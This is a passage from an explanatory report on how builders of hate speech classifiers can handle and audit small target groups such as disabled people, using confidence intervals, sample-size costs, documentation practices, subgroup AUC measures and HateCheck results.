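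The evidence therefore gives little support for dropping disability from the training data to protect ordinary speech. Where exclusion reduces wrongful flags, it probably does so by making the classifier less likely to flag anything about disability, including attacks. Adding harmless posts addresses the cause more directly. According to Parent and colleagues, Zueva and colleagues did this for Russian in 2020 by training on artificial harmless sentences about protected groups. Builders who compare versions trained with and without the category can also measure wrongful flags if they add ordinary posts about disability, including angry ones, to the test set.

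## Deciding what to do with a small category: sample sizes and options

A builder might have 10,000 labelled posts, of which 2,000 are hateful and 60 of those attack disabled people. Sixty posts may be too few for a classifier to learn from, or too few to measure its recall. Builders often treat these as one problem, but the remedies differ. A classifier may well learn something about ableism from 60 posts, even if the test set contains too few of them to measure how much. A thousand test posts would give a precise recall figure even for a classifier that had never trained on attacks on disabled people.

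### Enough to measure with

Recall on a test set is only an estimate, because a different batch of posts would have given a somewhat different figure. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that, over many repeated tests, contains the true recall about 95% of the time. The Wilson interval works well for small test sets. If a classifier catches a share r of n hateful posts, the limits are

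[r + z²/(2n) ± (z/(2n)) √(4n r(1 − r) + z²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For the Paralympics tweets, where Burnap and Williams caught 31 of 51 attacks, r is 0.608 and the formula becomes (0.645 ± 0.139) / 1.075. True recall on tweets like these could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 73%.

If the builder with 60 posts sets aside a fifth for testing, the test set has 12 posts. If the classifier catches 7 of them, the interval for its catch rate runs from 32% to 81%, so the result is consistent with catching anywhere from about a third to about four-fifths of attacks.

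| Attacks caught | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 12 | 58% | 32% to 81% |
| 31 of 51 | 61% | 47% to 73% |
| 36 of 60 | 60% | 47% to 71% |
| 66 of 110 | 60% | 51% to 69% |
| 222 of 370 | 60% | 55% to 65% |

A test set of 110 examples is realistic for a rare category in a large corpus. *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (2026) used the Berkeley corpus to study a rare class of hate aimed at religious groups. An 80/20 split of about 39,500 comments left 424 examples of the class for training and 110 for testing. Those 110 cover eight religious groups, an average of about 14 each, so a result for any one religion would be nearly as imprecise as the result from 12 posts.

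Many papers use a simpler interval, r ± z√(r(1 − r)/n), which can fail badly on small test sets. If a classifier catches 11 of 12 attacks, the simple interval runs from 76% to an impossible 107%, while the Wilson interval runs from 65% to 99%. If the classifier catches all 12, the simple interval shrinks to exactly 100%, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated thousands of small tests with a known true accuracy. Even with 100 questions per test, the simple 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval contained it close to 95% of the time at every test size they tried.

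F1 is not a simple proportion, so it requires a different method. Bowyer and colleagues start from the four counts in the test table (hateful posts caught, hateful posts missed, harmless posts flagged and harmless posts passed). They add 1 to each count and draw a few thousand random sets of proportions consistent with the counts. They then calculate F1 for each set and report the range containing the middle 95% of the values.

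A score of zero also needs an interval. Burnap and Williams's race classifier caught none of the 51 attacks on disabled people. To find the highest recall p that this result leaves plausible, one can ask when 51 misses in a row would still happen 5% of the time:

(1 − p)⁵¹ = 0.05

If a classifier catches none of 51 test posts attacking a group, it could still catch up to 5.7% of such attacks in general (a one-sided 95% bound). Dividing 3 by the number of posts gives almost the same figure. With 12 posts and none caught, the bound is 22%.

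All these formulas assume that the posts are independent. Twelve replies in one thread, or 51 tweets about one sporting event, may share wording and so carry less information than the same number of unrelated posts. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests with related questions, the intervals that ignored the relation were too narrow.

### What a tighter estimate costs

Medical researchers face the same problem when they test a diagnosis for a rare disease. Malhotra and Indrayan (2010), in *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity*, use a formula that also works for recall, which doctors call sensitivity:

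posts to label = z² r(1 − r) / (L² × prevalence)

Here r is the recall the builder expects, L is the acceptable margin of error, and prevalence is the share of sampled posts that attack the group. With an expected recall of 60% and a margin of 5 percentage points, the builder needs about 370 attacks. In Burnap and Williams's data, 2.66% of the tweets were hateful. At that rate, the builder would have to label about 13,900 tweets to find 370 attacks. Because L is squared, doubling the margin to 10 points cuts the number of tweets to a quarter, about 3,500.

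The 2.66% rate applies to tweets containing "paralympic", and other ways of finding posts can cost far more. In *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (2017), annotators labelled about 25,000 tweets containing a term from a hate lexicon, and only 5% were judged hate speech by a majority of annotators. Hate speech is even rarer in random tweets (0.29% in the estimate by Tonneau and colleagues). The table assumes four judgments per post, the minimum Burnap and Williams required, and an invented price of 10 cents per judgment.

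| Where the posts come from | Share attacking disabled people | Posts to label for 370 attacks | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets containing "paralympic" | 2.66% | 13,900 | $5,600 |
| Tweets with a term from a hate lexicon, if 3% of the hateful ones attack disabled people | 0.15% | 247,000 | $99,000 |
| Random tweets, if 1% of the hateful ones attack disabled people | 0.0029% | 12.8 million | $5.1 million |

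In practice, the number of posts to label would be a little higher, because annotators cannot settle on a label for every post. Burnap and Williams discarded 86 of their 2,000 tweets for this reason. The source that needs the least labeling also has a weakness that more labels cannot fix. Its 370 attacks would all target Paralympic athletes, so they would give a precise recall figure for attacks on those athletes but not for the category as a whole.

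A team with a small budget can get a good estimate of wrongful flags long before it can get one of recall. To estimate a false positive rate of about 5% to within 2 points, the builder needs roughly 460 harmless posts about disability, and nearly every tweet in a "paralympic" sample would qualify.

Not every decision needs a margin of 5 points. If a platform requires a recall of at least 80%, it can already reject a classifier for posts like these if it catches only 31 of 51, because the upper end of the interval is 73%.

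### Enough to learn from

There is no comparable formula for the number of training examples a group needs. The closest evidence comes from research on extending hate speech detection to new languages. In *Data-Efficient Strategies for Expanding Hate Speech Detection into Under-Resourced Languages*, Röttger, Nozza and colleagues (2022) trained models on between 10 and 2,000 labelled posts in Arabic, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish. They scored each model by averaging its F1 scores for hateful and harmless posts. An Italian model scored 0.40 after training on 20 posts, 0.73 after 200 and 0.79 after 2,000. About 42% of the Italian posts were hateful, so most of the gain came from the first 80 or so hateful examples. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Natural Language Inference for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) repeated the experiment at 20, 200 and 2,000 posts and found that the gains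 levelled off in the same way.

Training on other hate speech first can partly make up for a shortage of examples in a small category. A multilingual model that had first trained on 20,000 English posts scored 0.63 with only 20 Italian ones. The 1,940 attacks on other groups in the invented corpus might help with a disability category in the same way, though probably less, since Yoder and colleagues found poor transfer between broad categories.

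Röttger and colleagues also found that each doubling of the data raised the score by a roughly constant amount, between 2 and 6 points for models trained on one language and between 1 and 3 for those also trained on a particular English dataset. If the same pattern holds for categories, going from 60 posts to 120 would help about as much as going from 600 to 1,200. This is a reason to label a small batch, retrain and check the result before paying for more labels.

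But more examples do not guarantee a better classifier. As one model's Arabic training data grew from 20 posts to 2,000, its score on other posts from the same dataset rose from 0.52 to 0.70. On a separate suite of Arabic test sentences, its score fell from 0.60 to 0.31 because the model came closer to labelling everything harmless. The same happened in Hindi. The Arabic and Hindi datasets had the smallest shares of hateful posts, which may partly explain the result. Builders can better judge whether extra examples help by testing the model on posts from another source.

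Some groups need few or no training examples of their own. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, kept the size of the training set fixed and varied one group's share of it from 0% to 100%. A model that reads chest X-rays was equally accurate for older patients whether or not it had trained on any. A model that classifies skin images was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had trained on none of them. Neither a group's scarcity in the earlier training data nor the model's initial accuracy on that group reliably predicted how much its share would matter.

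A better predictor was how differently the pretrained model represents the two groups. Alloula and colleagues measure this with a distance ε that runs from 0, when the representations of the groups are indistinguishable, to 1, when they do not overlap. They compare posts or images with the same label, so that a difference in the amount of hate does not count. If the representations stay fixed and only the model's final layer is retrained, then

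change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

For instance, if ε is 0.02 and overall accuracy shifts by 1 point, changing the group's share of the training data could move the group's accuracy by at most 5 points.

This result is not a strong reason to drop the 60 disability posts and expect the classifier to generalise without them. Estimates of ε from small samples are noisy and tend to be too high, and Alloula and colleagues say theirs may be unreliable for one group of 60 images. The effects were stronger when they retrained the whole model, as developers of hate speech classifiers commonly do. They also warn that people could misuse the finding to avoid investing in data on marginalised groups.

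### Five ways to handle 60 posts

The builder can give disability its own class, file the posts under a general "hateful" label with a tag for the target, merge them with a related category, keep them all for testing, or delete them. With a fifth of the data set aside for testing, the 60 attacks end up as follows:

| What the builder does | In training | In testing | Can the builder report recall for disability? |
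|---|---|---|---|
| Separate class | 48 | 12 | Yes, very roughly |
| General "hateful" label with a target tag | 48 | 12 | Yes, very roughly |
| Merger with a related category | 48 | 12 | Only if the original tag survives |
| All reserved for testing | 0 | 60 | Yes, to within about 12 points |
| Deletion | 0 | 0 | No |

A separate class lets moderators see whom a post attacks, which is useful if, say, reviewers with knowledge of disability handle those cases. It can work with few examples. In Burnap and Williams's classifier with a class for each kind of hate, recall was 61% for disability, with 51 examples, and 41% for sexual orientation, with 183. A class drawn from more than one event would probably be harder to learn. Classifiers usually fail on a small class by rarely choosing it. Recall for that class alone overstates how much hate the classifier misses, so the builder should check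 which labels the missed posts received. If the classifier labels 5 of 12 attacks as disability hate, 4 as another kind of hate and 3 as harmless, recall for the class is 42%, yet the classifier labelled 9 of the 12 as hateful.

Using a general label with a target tag, as in HateXplain, avoids the problem of a tiny class. Casula and Tonelli (2024), in *A Target-Aware Analysis of Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection*, labelled 35,243 posts from the Berkeley corpus this way to test whether synthetic posts help with rare targets. Posts, including harmless ones, received a tag if at least half of their annotators had chosen that characteristic. However, the classifier can fail to learn from the 48 disability posts, which are 3% of its hateful training posts, and this would show up only by measuring recall for disability separately.

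Merging categories gives a more precise estimate of recall. Suppose the corpus also has 140 attacks on older people and the builder combines the two categories into "age and disability". The test set then has 40 attacks, and catching 24 of them gives a recall of 60% with an interval of 45% to 74%, much narrower than 12 posts allow. But 28 of the 40 attacks concern age, so the classifier could reach 60% by catching 24 of those and none of the 12 on disabled people. If the builder keeps the original tags beside the merged label, anyone can check for this without rereading the posts.

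Reserving all 60 examples for testing narrows the confidence interval for recall from 32%–81% to about 47%–71%. This is the right choice for a team that has bought a classifier and cannot retrain it. If a team trains its own, the classifier will see no examples of hate speech against disabled people during training, which will probably lower its recall for that group.

Such a team can usually avoid the choice with cross-validation. The team divides the data into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats this until it has tested on every part. Each model trains on about 48 of the 60 attacks, and every attack is classified by a model that was not trained on it. The team then trains the final classifier on all 60. Burnap and Williams used ten parts, so they could test on all 51 attacks and still train on most of them. Copies of the same post have to stay in the same part,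 or the classifier will be tested on posts it has effectively memorised.

Deleting a small category is quick, and it is better than leaving attacks in the data labelled "harmless". Removing an unusual category may not make the remaining hate easier to learn, though some builders may hope it will. Yoder and colleagues tested a version of this idea by removing hate against dominant groups, such as men or white people, and found no consistent improvement over removing a random set of targets.

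Deleting a small category can raise the overall score, which makes the harm hard to see. Suppose a classifier catches 5 of 12 attacks on disabled people and 310 of 388 attacks on other groups, an overall recall of 78.8%. If the builder deletes the 12 attacks on disabled people from the test set, recall rises to 79.9%, although the classifier has not changed.

### Too few for a class, but worth keeping

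A builder may reasonably decide that 48 training posts are too few for a separate class, but this doesn't justify removing them from the training data of a classifier that only decides whether a post is hateful.

A classifier with several classes typically learns a separate set of final weights for each one. It learns when to raise the "disability" score only from the 48 disability posts, so if those posts are unusual, they can distort that class badly. A hateful-or-not classifier has a single score for hate, and all 1,600 hateful training posts help to shape it. Deleting the 48 disability posts leaves 1,552 hateful posts. This doesn't make training more stable, and it removes the only examples of how people attack this group.

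Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, describe the trade-off with a formula for a model's error on one group:

error ≈ σ² / n_gᵖ + τ² / n^q + δ

n_g is the number of training examples from the group, and n is the number from all groups. The constants σ and τ set how much each kind of example matters, p and q set how fast the benefit fades, and δ is the error that no amount of data removes. Deleting the 48 posts reduces n by 0.6%, from 8,000 to 7,952, so the error for other groups barely changes. But the deletion leaves no hateful examples about disability, and the error for that group rises unless σ is very small.

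The formula cannot predict by how much, because it applies only above a minimum group size, which ranged from 50 to 2,500 in the five datasets to which Rolf and colleagues fitted it. Those datasets held photographs, skin images, book reviews, student records and census data, and none concerned hate speech. In the experiments, the lowest overall error required at least some examples of each group, and in the two image datasets, error for the whole population rose sharply when one group nearly vanished from the training data.

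The same formula gives the mix of training data that minimises overall error. If two groups are equally hard to learn and p is 0.5, roughly the value for the photographs, a group that supplies 3% of the posts should make up about 9% of the training set. So even a builder who cares only about overall error has a reason to over-represent a small group. If no more posts from that group are available, the builder can count each existing one several times. In Rolf's experiments, this kind of weighting helped most when a group was very scarce, but it helped less than a better mix of data and made predictions worse for the book reviews.

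The findings of Alloula and colleagues also fit this advice. If the pretrained model already treats attacks on disabled people much like other attacks, deleting the 48 posts does little harm, but keeping them takes no extra work because they are already labelled. If the model treats these attacks differently, the 48 posts may be the most useful in the corpus.

Keeping a small group in the training data can do harm if many of the labels are wrong, which relabelling solves. It can also do harm if a word for the group, such as "disabled", appears almost only in hateful posts, in which case the builder should add harmless posts that use the word. Bias audits in hiring also have thresholds for small groups, but those concern what an auditor has to report, and a builder should not use them to decide what to train on.

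For most builders with 60 posts, the best starting point is the general "hateful" label with a target tag, tested by cross-validation. They can add a separate class later, when they have more examples or moderators need one.

### Recording an exclusion

A builder who excludes a category anyway should record the exclusion for people who will use the data or the classifier. The record can go in a datasheet, which accompanies a dataset and describes how its builders made it, what it contains and which uses it suits. A model card gives similar information about a trained model and usually includes results for different groups. Bhandari argues that builders of hate speech datasets should disclose their choices at every step, so that later users can judge whether the data fits another task.

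The record can be short. *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* notes that its researchers dropped 77 comments from the target class because these met the criterion for no individual religion, which left 39,488 comments. One sentence gives the number removed, the reason and the number left. For a whole protected group, a reader also needs to know what the exclusion did to the classifier and where not to use it. In the invented corpus, the entries might look like this:

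| What to record | Datasheet | Model card |
|---|---|---|
| Counts | 60 of 2,000 hateful posts attacked disabled people; 150 of 8,000 harmless posts mentioned disability. The builder removed all 210. | The training data contained no posts labelled as being about disability. |
| Reason | The builder wanted one class per target and at least 100 hateful posts in each, a limit set before training. | Same as in the datasheet. |
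| Known effect | The data cannot show how a classifier treats posts about disability. | The classifier caught 21 of the 60 removed attacks (24% to 48%). A hateful-or-not version trained with them caught 36 in cross-validation (47% to 71%). |
| Unfit uses | Training or testing a classifier for a policy that protects disabled people, unless the user adds other data. | Automatic moderation of disability forums; any claim to cover every group in a policy that lists disability. |

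The count of posts about a removed group should be taken before the removal and should list hateful and harmless posts separately, so that later builders can see whether combining several datasets would give them enough of each. It also helps to say when the builder set the minimum size, because a limit chosen after seeing the results could be used to remove whichever group had the worst results.

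If nobody measured the effect, the builder should write "not measured" in the model card, because readers can easily take an empty field to mean no effect. The builder should record the exclusion in both the model card and the datasheet, since a platform that installs the classifier may never see the datasheet. If privacy rules and the platform's terms allow it, the builder should also store the removed posts, or at least their identifiers, with their labels. Sixty attacks from one corpus and 80 from another would be enough to start measuring recall, but only if both builders kept them.

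## Auditing a classifier for a group with few test examples

Researchers often test hate speech classifiers without checking how they treat different groups. Vergani (2026), in *Can AI reliably detect online hate?*, summarises a review by Aqsa Iftikhar and Ramesh Kumar Ayyasamy of 56 peer-reviewed studies from 2017 to 2025. Only 20 of the studies (35.7%) fully reported a fairness or bias analysis, though those published after 2022 were about twice as likely to do so as earlier ones. Even a full analysis can leave out disability, as HateXplain's fairness score does.

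An audit that covers small groups has five steps:

1. List every group that the platform's policy protects.
2. Count the hateful and harmless test posts for each group.
3. Report recall and the false positive rate for each group, with intervals.
4. Add constructed test sentences, especially for groups with few real posts.
5. State which groups the audit could not assess.

### How an average hides a failure

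Suppose a test set has 1,000 hateful posts, and 20 of them (2%) attack disabled people. The classifier catches 80% of the attacks on other groups but only 10% of those on disabled people. Its overall recall is

0.98 × 80% + 0.02 × 10% = 78.6%

Overall recall is 1.4 points lower than it would be if the classifier had treated every group equally. The margin of error for recall on 1,000 posts is about 2.5 points, so nobody could spot the failure from the overall figure.

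deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, a paper on auditing deployed AI systems, works out when this can happen. An overall audit can pass a system that fails one group if the group's share of the cases is below

(τ − p₀) / (p_G − p₀)

where τ is the highest overall failure rate that the audit allows, p₀ is the failure rate for everyone else and p_G is the rate for the group. If the audit allows a classifier to miss 25% of attacks, and it misses 20% of attacks on other groups and 90% of those on disabled people, the limit is about 7%. Disability is probably below that in most datasets.

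Attacks on disabled people are so rare that a random sample would have to be very large to include enough of them. An auditor can label far fewer posts by sampling posts about disability separately, as long as those posts are weighted by their true share of all posts when calculating the overall figure.

Some fairness measures, like the average, can hide a large gap for a small group. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) discuss one that multiplies each group's gap by the group's share of the population. Applied to recall, it would turn the 70-point gap for disabled people into 1.4. A 3-point gap for a group with half the posts would score higher, at 1.5.

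### Listing the groups and counting their posts

The list of groups should come from the policy, because the labels in a test set may leave some groups out. Meta's policy, for example, protects disabled people and people with serious diseases as separate groups, so the second group needs its own row in the results even if the test set has no posts about it. The auditor should also settle the list before seeing any results. Otherwise a platform could merge a group on which the classifier does badly with one on which it does well.

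Splitting groups further quickly leaves few test examples in each. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) describes a test set of 5,000 hospital patients that included 2,689 women, 620 women over 80, and only 6 Hispanic women over 80. Auditing a classifier on attacks against disabled women, or against deaf people in particular, will have the same problem. It may still be worth listing these groups, if only to record how little data there is.

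Hateful and harmless posts need separate counts. It also helps to count authors and threads, since posts from the same author or thread may not be independent. Herlihy and colleagues examined speech recognition errors in 4,282 recordings from only 105 speakers. When they treated every recording as independent, they found apparent evidence that race and gender combined to affect errors in a way that neither explained separately. That evidence disappeared when they averaged the results for each speaker.

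*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) warns that results for separate groups may be invalid if selection bias has made the test data unrepresentative. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of ableist posts with slurs and 30% of those without. If the test set came from a keyword search, and 80% of its ableist posts contain slurs, recall on the test set is 78%. If only 35% of the ableist posts on the platform contain slurs, recall there is 51%. An auditor who knows how common slurs are in both sets of ableist posts can reweight the results, but must assume that the test posts of each kind resemble those on the platform.

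### Reporting the results with intervals

Here is an invented audit of the classifier with 78.6% recall. The policy protects six groups, and the brackets contain 95% Wilson intervals:

| Group | Attacks caught | Recall | Harmless posts flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 328 of 400 | 82% (78–85%) | 25 of 500 | 5% (3–7%) |
| Religion | 240 of 300 | 80% (75–84%) | 24 of 400 | 6% (4–9%) |
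| Women | 214 of 277 | 77% (72–82%) | 24 of 600 | 4% (3–6%) |
| Disability | 2 of 20 | 10% (3–30%) | 18 of 150 | 12% (8–18%) |
| Serious disease | 2 of 3 | 67% (21–94%) | 2 of 40 | 5% (1–17%) |
| Caste | 0 of 0 | Not assessed | 0 of 0 | Not assessed |

Twenty posts are enough to show that the classifier fails on disability, because even the top of the interval is far below the recall for other groups. Detecting a moderate failure would take more posts. If the classifier had caught 14 of the 20, the interval would run from 48% to 85%, so the classifier could be treating the groups equally or missing half of the attacks.

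Ferrara and colleagues calculate how large a gap between groups must be for a test to detect it. They compare rates of unfavourable decisions, but the calculation also works for recall if one counts only hateful posts and treats a miss as the unfavourable decision. The more hateful posts a classifier misses overall, the harder it is to show that one group fares worse than the rest. If it misses 30% overall, it must miss at least 6 of a group's 10 test posts before the difference is statistically significant. If it misses half, it must miss 9 of the 10. If it misses 90%, even missing all of the group's test posts is significant only when there are at least 35 of them.

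They call the range where no result could be significant the "no-power" zone. For a group in this zone, the lack of a significant gap gives no information about whether a gap exists. Similarly, Herlihy and colleagues found that the intervals for missed patients in their hospital data were wide and mostly overlapped. They conclude that the samples were too small, not that the system treated the groups equally.

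Testing many groups increases the risk of false alarms. With ten groups and a 5% chance of a false alarm for each, the chance of at least one is about 40% if the tests are independent. deVadoss addresses this by dividing the permitted error rate by the number of groups, but each group then needs more test posts. For a first audit, accepting some false alarms is probably better, because the auditor can check an alarm with a second batch of posts, whereas nobody is likely to follow up a missed failure.

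### Telling a low score from a confused classifier

Recall and the false positive rate depend on the platform's threshold. An auditor who has the classifier's scores can also find out why it fails a group. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) proposes three measures for this, which Jigsaw later used in its competition. Each is a version of AUC, the probability that a random hateful post scores higher than a random harmless one. An AUC of 1 means that some threshold separates the two perfectly, and random guessing gives 0.5.

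The measures differ in which posts they compare. For disability:

- Subgroup AUC compares attacks on disabled people with harmless posts about disability. A low value means that the classifier cannot tell the two apart.
- BPSN AUC ("background positive, subgroup negative") compares attacks on other groups with harmless posts about disability. A low value points to wrongful flags.
- BNSP AUC ("background negative, subgroup positive") compares attacks on disabled people with harmless posts about other subjects. A low value points to missed attacks.

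Suppose a classifier gives twelve posts these scores:

| Posts | Scores |
|---|---|
| Attacks on other groups | 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 |
| Harmless posts about other subjects | 0.05, 0.30, 0.40 |
| Attacks on disabled people | 0.25, 0.35, 0.60 |
| Harmless posts about disability | 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 |

Every attack on disabled people scores higher than every harmless post about disability, so subgroup AUC is 1. BPSN AUC is also 1. But an attack on disabled people outscores a harmless post about something else in only six of the nine possible pairs, so BNSP AUC is 0.67. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier catches all the attacks on other groups but only one of the three on disabled people.

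This classifier can detect ableism but scores it too low. A threshold of 0.22 for posts about disability would catch all three attacks with no wrongful flags, provided the platform can tell which posts are about disability. If subgroup AUC were low, no threshold would help much, and the classifier would probably need more training examples.

These measures don't replace recall, because they don't show how many attacks the platform misses at the threshold it uses. They are also imprecise when a group has only 20 attacks, and they depend on the labels being reliable, which is doubtful for subtle ableism. Borkan and colleagues show results only for identities with more than 100 short comments, which again leaves mental illness as the only disability label.

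### Borrowing information from other groups

Statisticians can sometimes make a small group's estimate more accurate by using data on other groups. *SureMap* (2024) describes two extremes in estimating results by group. One is to estimate each group's result from its own data alone, which is unreliable for small groups. The other is to give every group the overall result, which is stable but hides any differences between groups. Most methods that use other groups' data fall between the two.

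A hierarchical model treats the groups' true recalls as values scattered around a common average. In the version that Herlihy and colleagues derive, the estimate for a group is

μ + [τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)] × (r − μ)

Here r is the recall on the group's own n posts, μ is the average recall across groups, τ is how widely the groups' true recalls vary, and σ² is the variance of the result for a single post. The fewer posts a group has, the more the formula pulls the group's estimated recall towards the average.

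This pull toward the average can badly mislead an auditor. Suppose average recall is 80%, τ is 10 points and σ² is 0.16. For the classifier that caught 2 of 20 attacks on disabled people, the formula gives an estimate of 41% instead of 10%, which is above the top of the interval calculated from the group's own posts (30%). With 200 posts and the same 10% recall, the estimate would be 15%. In practice the auditor would estimate τ from the results, and a very low figure for disability would increase τ and weaken the pull, but some of the distortion would remain.

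| Method | How it estimates a group's recall | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Separate estimates | Uses only the group's own posts | Nothing about how groups compare |
| Pooled estimate | Gives every group the overall recall | All groups have the same recall |
| James–Stein | Moves every group towards the average by the same proportion | Total error across groups matters more than the error for any one group |
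| Hierarchical model | Moves small groups furthest towards the average | The groups' true recalls follow one bell curve |
| Structured regression | Predicts recall from features such as disability, gender and type of post | Groups that share features have similar results, with few exceptions |

Structured regression, Herlihy and colleagues' own method, includes a separate term for each group but penalises large terms, so it treats a group as an exception only when there is enough evidence in the data. It works best for overlapping groups. An estimate for disabled women, for instance, can draw on results for disabled people and for women. An estimate for disabled people as a whole has fewer related results to draw on, though it can still use features such as the share of posts that contain slurs.

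Herlihy and colleagues tested these methods on repeated samples of 5,000 from a much larger set of hospital records, so they knew the true values. James–Stein, the hierarchical model and structured regression were all considerably more accurate than estimating each group separately, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Structured regression also produced intervals up to 20% narrower than the standard ones that still contained the true value about as often as they should.

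Borrowing information is most dangerous when the group differs from the source. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026), a study of estimates for small groups in educational testing, found that heavy borrowing increased error in this situation. If a classifier was trained without attacks on disabled people, the auditor has a specific reason to expect such a difference, and should rely on the group's own posts and accept a wide interval. If the audit includes a borrowed estimate for any group, the auditor should report the raw counts beside it, because borrowing tends to make groups look more alike than they are.

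### Constructed tests and HateCheck

An auditor can also write test posts. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known set for hate speech. Its creators reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations that work on online hate, then drew up 29 tests, each for one ability. Eighteen cover kinds of hate, such as threats, slurs and deliberate misspellings. The other eleven cover harmless posts that resemble hate, such as someone quoting an insult to condemn it.

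Most of the sentences come from templates with a gap for the group's name, such as "I hate [group]" and its harmless counterpart, "I love [group]". The team filled the gaps with seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Five annotators checked each sentence, and the team removed 173 because of doubts about a label or a template, leaving 3,728. Of these, 373 attack disabled people and 111 mention them harmlessly, according to *Classification is a RAG problem* (Willats, Pennington and colleagues, 2025).

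Röttger and colleagues tested two versions of BERT, one trained on Davidson and colleagues' tweets and the other on Founta and colleagues', along with two commercial services. These were the shares of template sentences that each classified correctly:

| Group | BERT, Davidson data | BERT, Founta data | Perspective, December 2020 | SiftNinja, January 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 34.9% | 52.3% | 80.5% | 23.0% |
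| Trans people | 69.1% | 69.4% | 80.8% | 26.4% |
| Gay people | 73.9% | 74.3% | 80.8% | 25.9% |
| Black people | 69.8% | 72.2% | 80.5% | 26.6% |
| Disabled people | 71.0% | 37.1% | 79.8% | 23.0% |
| Muslims | 72.2% | 73.6% | 79.6% | 27.6% |
| Immigrants | 70.5% | 58.9% | 80.5% | 25.9% |

The two BERT models had the same design, so the large difference on disability probably comes from their training data. Founta and colleagues' dataset has few attacks on disabled people.

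SiftNinja performed almost equally across groups because it let nearly everything through, catching only 9% of the hateful sentences in the full set. Perspective's results were also even across groups, but it wrongly flagged about half of the harmless sentences, including 96% of those that reject hate, such as "No [group] deserves to die". An audit that uses HateCheck should therefore report recall and the false positive rate for each group instead of a single accuracy figure.

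These results are now mainly of historical interest. When Willats and colleagues tested newer systems in 2025, OpenAI's moderation service caught all 2,563 hateful sentences and wrongly flagged 23 of the 1,165 harmless ones, counting only its hate categories. The test can no longer rank the best systems, because they make so few errors on it, but it can still identify weak ones. Perspective, for example, caught 81% of the same hateful sentences.

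The templates remain useful because an auditor can put new group names in the gaps. Willats and colleagues added Trump voters, furries (fans of animal characters with human traits) and homeless people, with 460 sentences for each. Perspective's F1 fell from 0.85 on the original groups to 0.14 on the new ones. Many policies don't protect those groups, so the drop isn't necessarily an error, but the same drop for "deaf people" or "people with Down's syndrome" would be. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) offers similar tests in ten other languages.

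Developers should not audit a classifier with the same tests they used to improve it. In *Hypothesis Engineering for Zero-Shot Hate Speech Detection*, Goldzycher and Schneider (2022) designed fixes for their system's errors on HateCheck. The fixes raised its accuracy there by 7.9 points. Because the system might then have been overfitted to HateCheck, they also tested it on comments from YouTube and Reddit. Accuracy on those rose by 10 points, so the improvement was not just overfitting.

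### Why a good template score is weak evidence

A template has to make sense for every group, so it cannot include most of what is specific to ableism, such as pity or doubts about whether someone is really disabled. Röttger and colleagues say that a good result shows only that a particular weakness is absent.

The gap between templates and real posts can be very large. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Targeted Identity Group Prediction in Hate Speech Corpora*, tested their Berkeley-trained model on HateCheck and on 7,801 hateful posts from Gab. The model predicts which groups a comment is about, regardless of whether the comment is hateful or supportive, so it does not detect hate itself.

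| Group | F1 on HateCheck | F1 on Gab |
|---|---|---|
| Disability | 0.957 | 0.237 |
| National origin | 0.941 | 0.402 |
| Race | 0.926 | 0.622 |
| Gender | 0.954 | 0.636 |
| Religion | 0.935 | 0.773 |
| Sexual orientation | 0.974 | 0.780 |

Scores fell for every group, and disability fell furthest in the ranking, from second place to last. The model's accuracy for disability on Gab was still 97.2%, but answering "not about disability" every time would have scored 96.9%. These figures imply that about 240 of the posts targeted disability and that the model identified roughly 34 of them, a recall of about 14%.

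Part of the drop may have other causes. The Gab annotators' category was "mental/physical health status", which is not quite the same as disability. The threshold may also have been too high for these posts. The model's AUC was 0.857, so it usually gave posts about disability higher scores than other posts. With a lower threshold, it would have found more of them but made more mistakes.

The result shows that a classifier can score almost perfectly on template sentences yet have very low recall on real posts, though it doesn't show how well any classifier detects ableist hate. It also matters for platforms that want a separate threshold for posts about disability, because they would first have to find those posts. Borkan and colleagues saw a milder form of the same problem when they tested two versions of Perspective. Real comments revealed more bias than templates did, although the bias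 affected largely the same groups in both.

Auditors should report template results in a separate column from results for real posts. A poor template result is good evidence of a problem, but a good one should not change a group's status from "not assessed" to "passed".

### Naming the groups that the audit could not assess

In the invented audit, the interval of 21% to 94% is too wide to tell whether the classifier protects people with serious diseases, and there are no test posts for caste. The published table should still include both groups, with their counts. A rule like Jigsaw's minimum of 500 examples would exclude both from the score, and a reader might assume that the classifier worked as well for them as for the other groups.

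The auditor should decide before the test when to label a group "not assessed". One reasonable rule is that a group can pass only if the test had a good chance of detecting a 20-point gap in recall. Otherwise the group is labeled "not assessed", unless its result is bad enough to fail, as it was for disability with 20 posts.

A group may also have enough test examples for one measure but not the other. With 150 harmless posts about disability, the audit can show that the classifier flags them more often than harmless posts about race. With only 40 harmless posts about serious disease, the estimated share flagged ranges from 1% to 17%, which is too wide to compare with the other groups. The platform can soon find more harmless posts, but until it also has enough attacks on people with serious diseases, it has no basis for claiming that its classifier protects them.

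## How bias audits in hiring and platform regulation treat small groups

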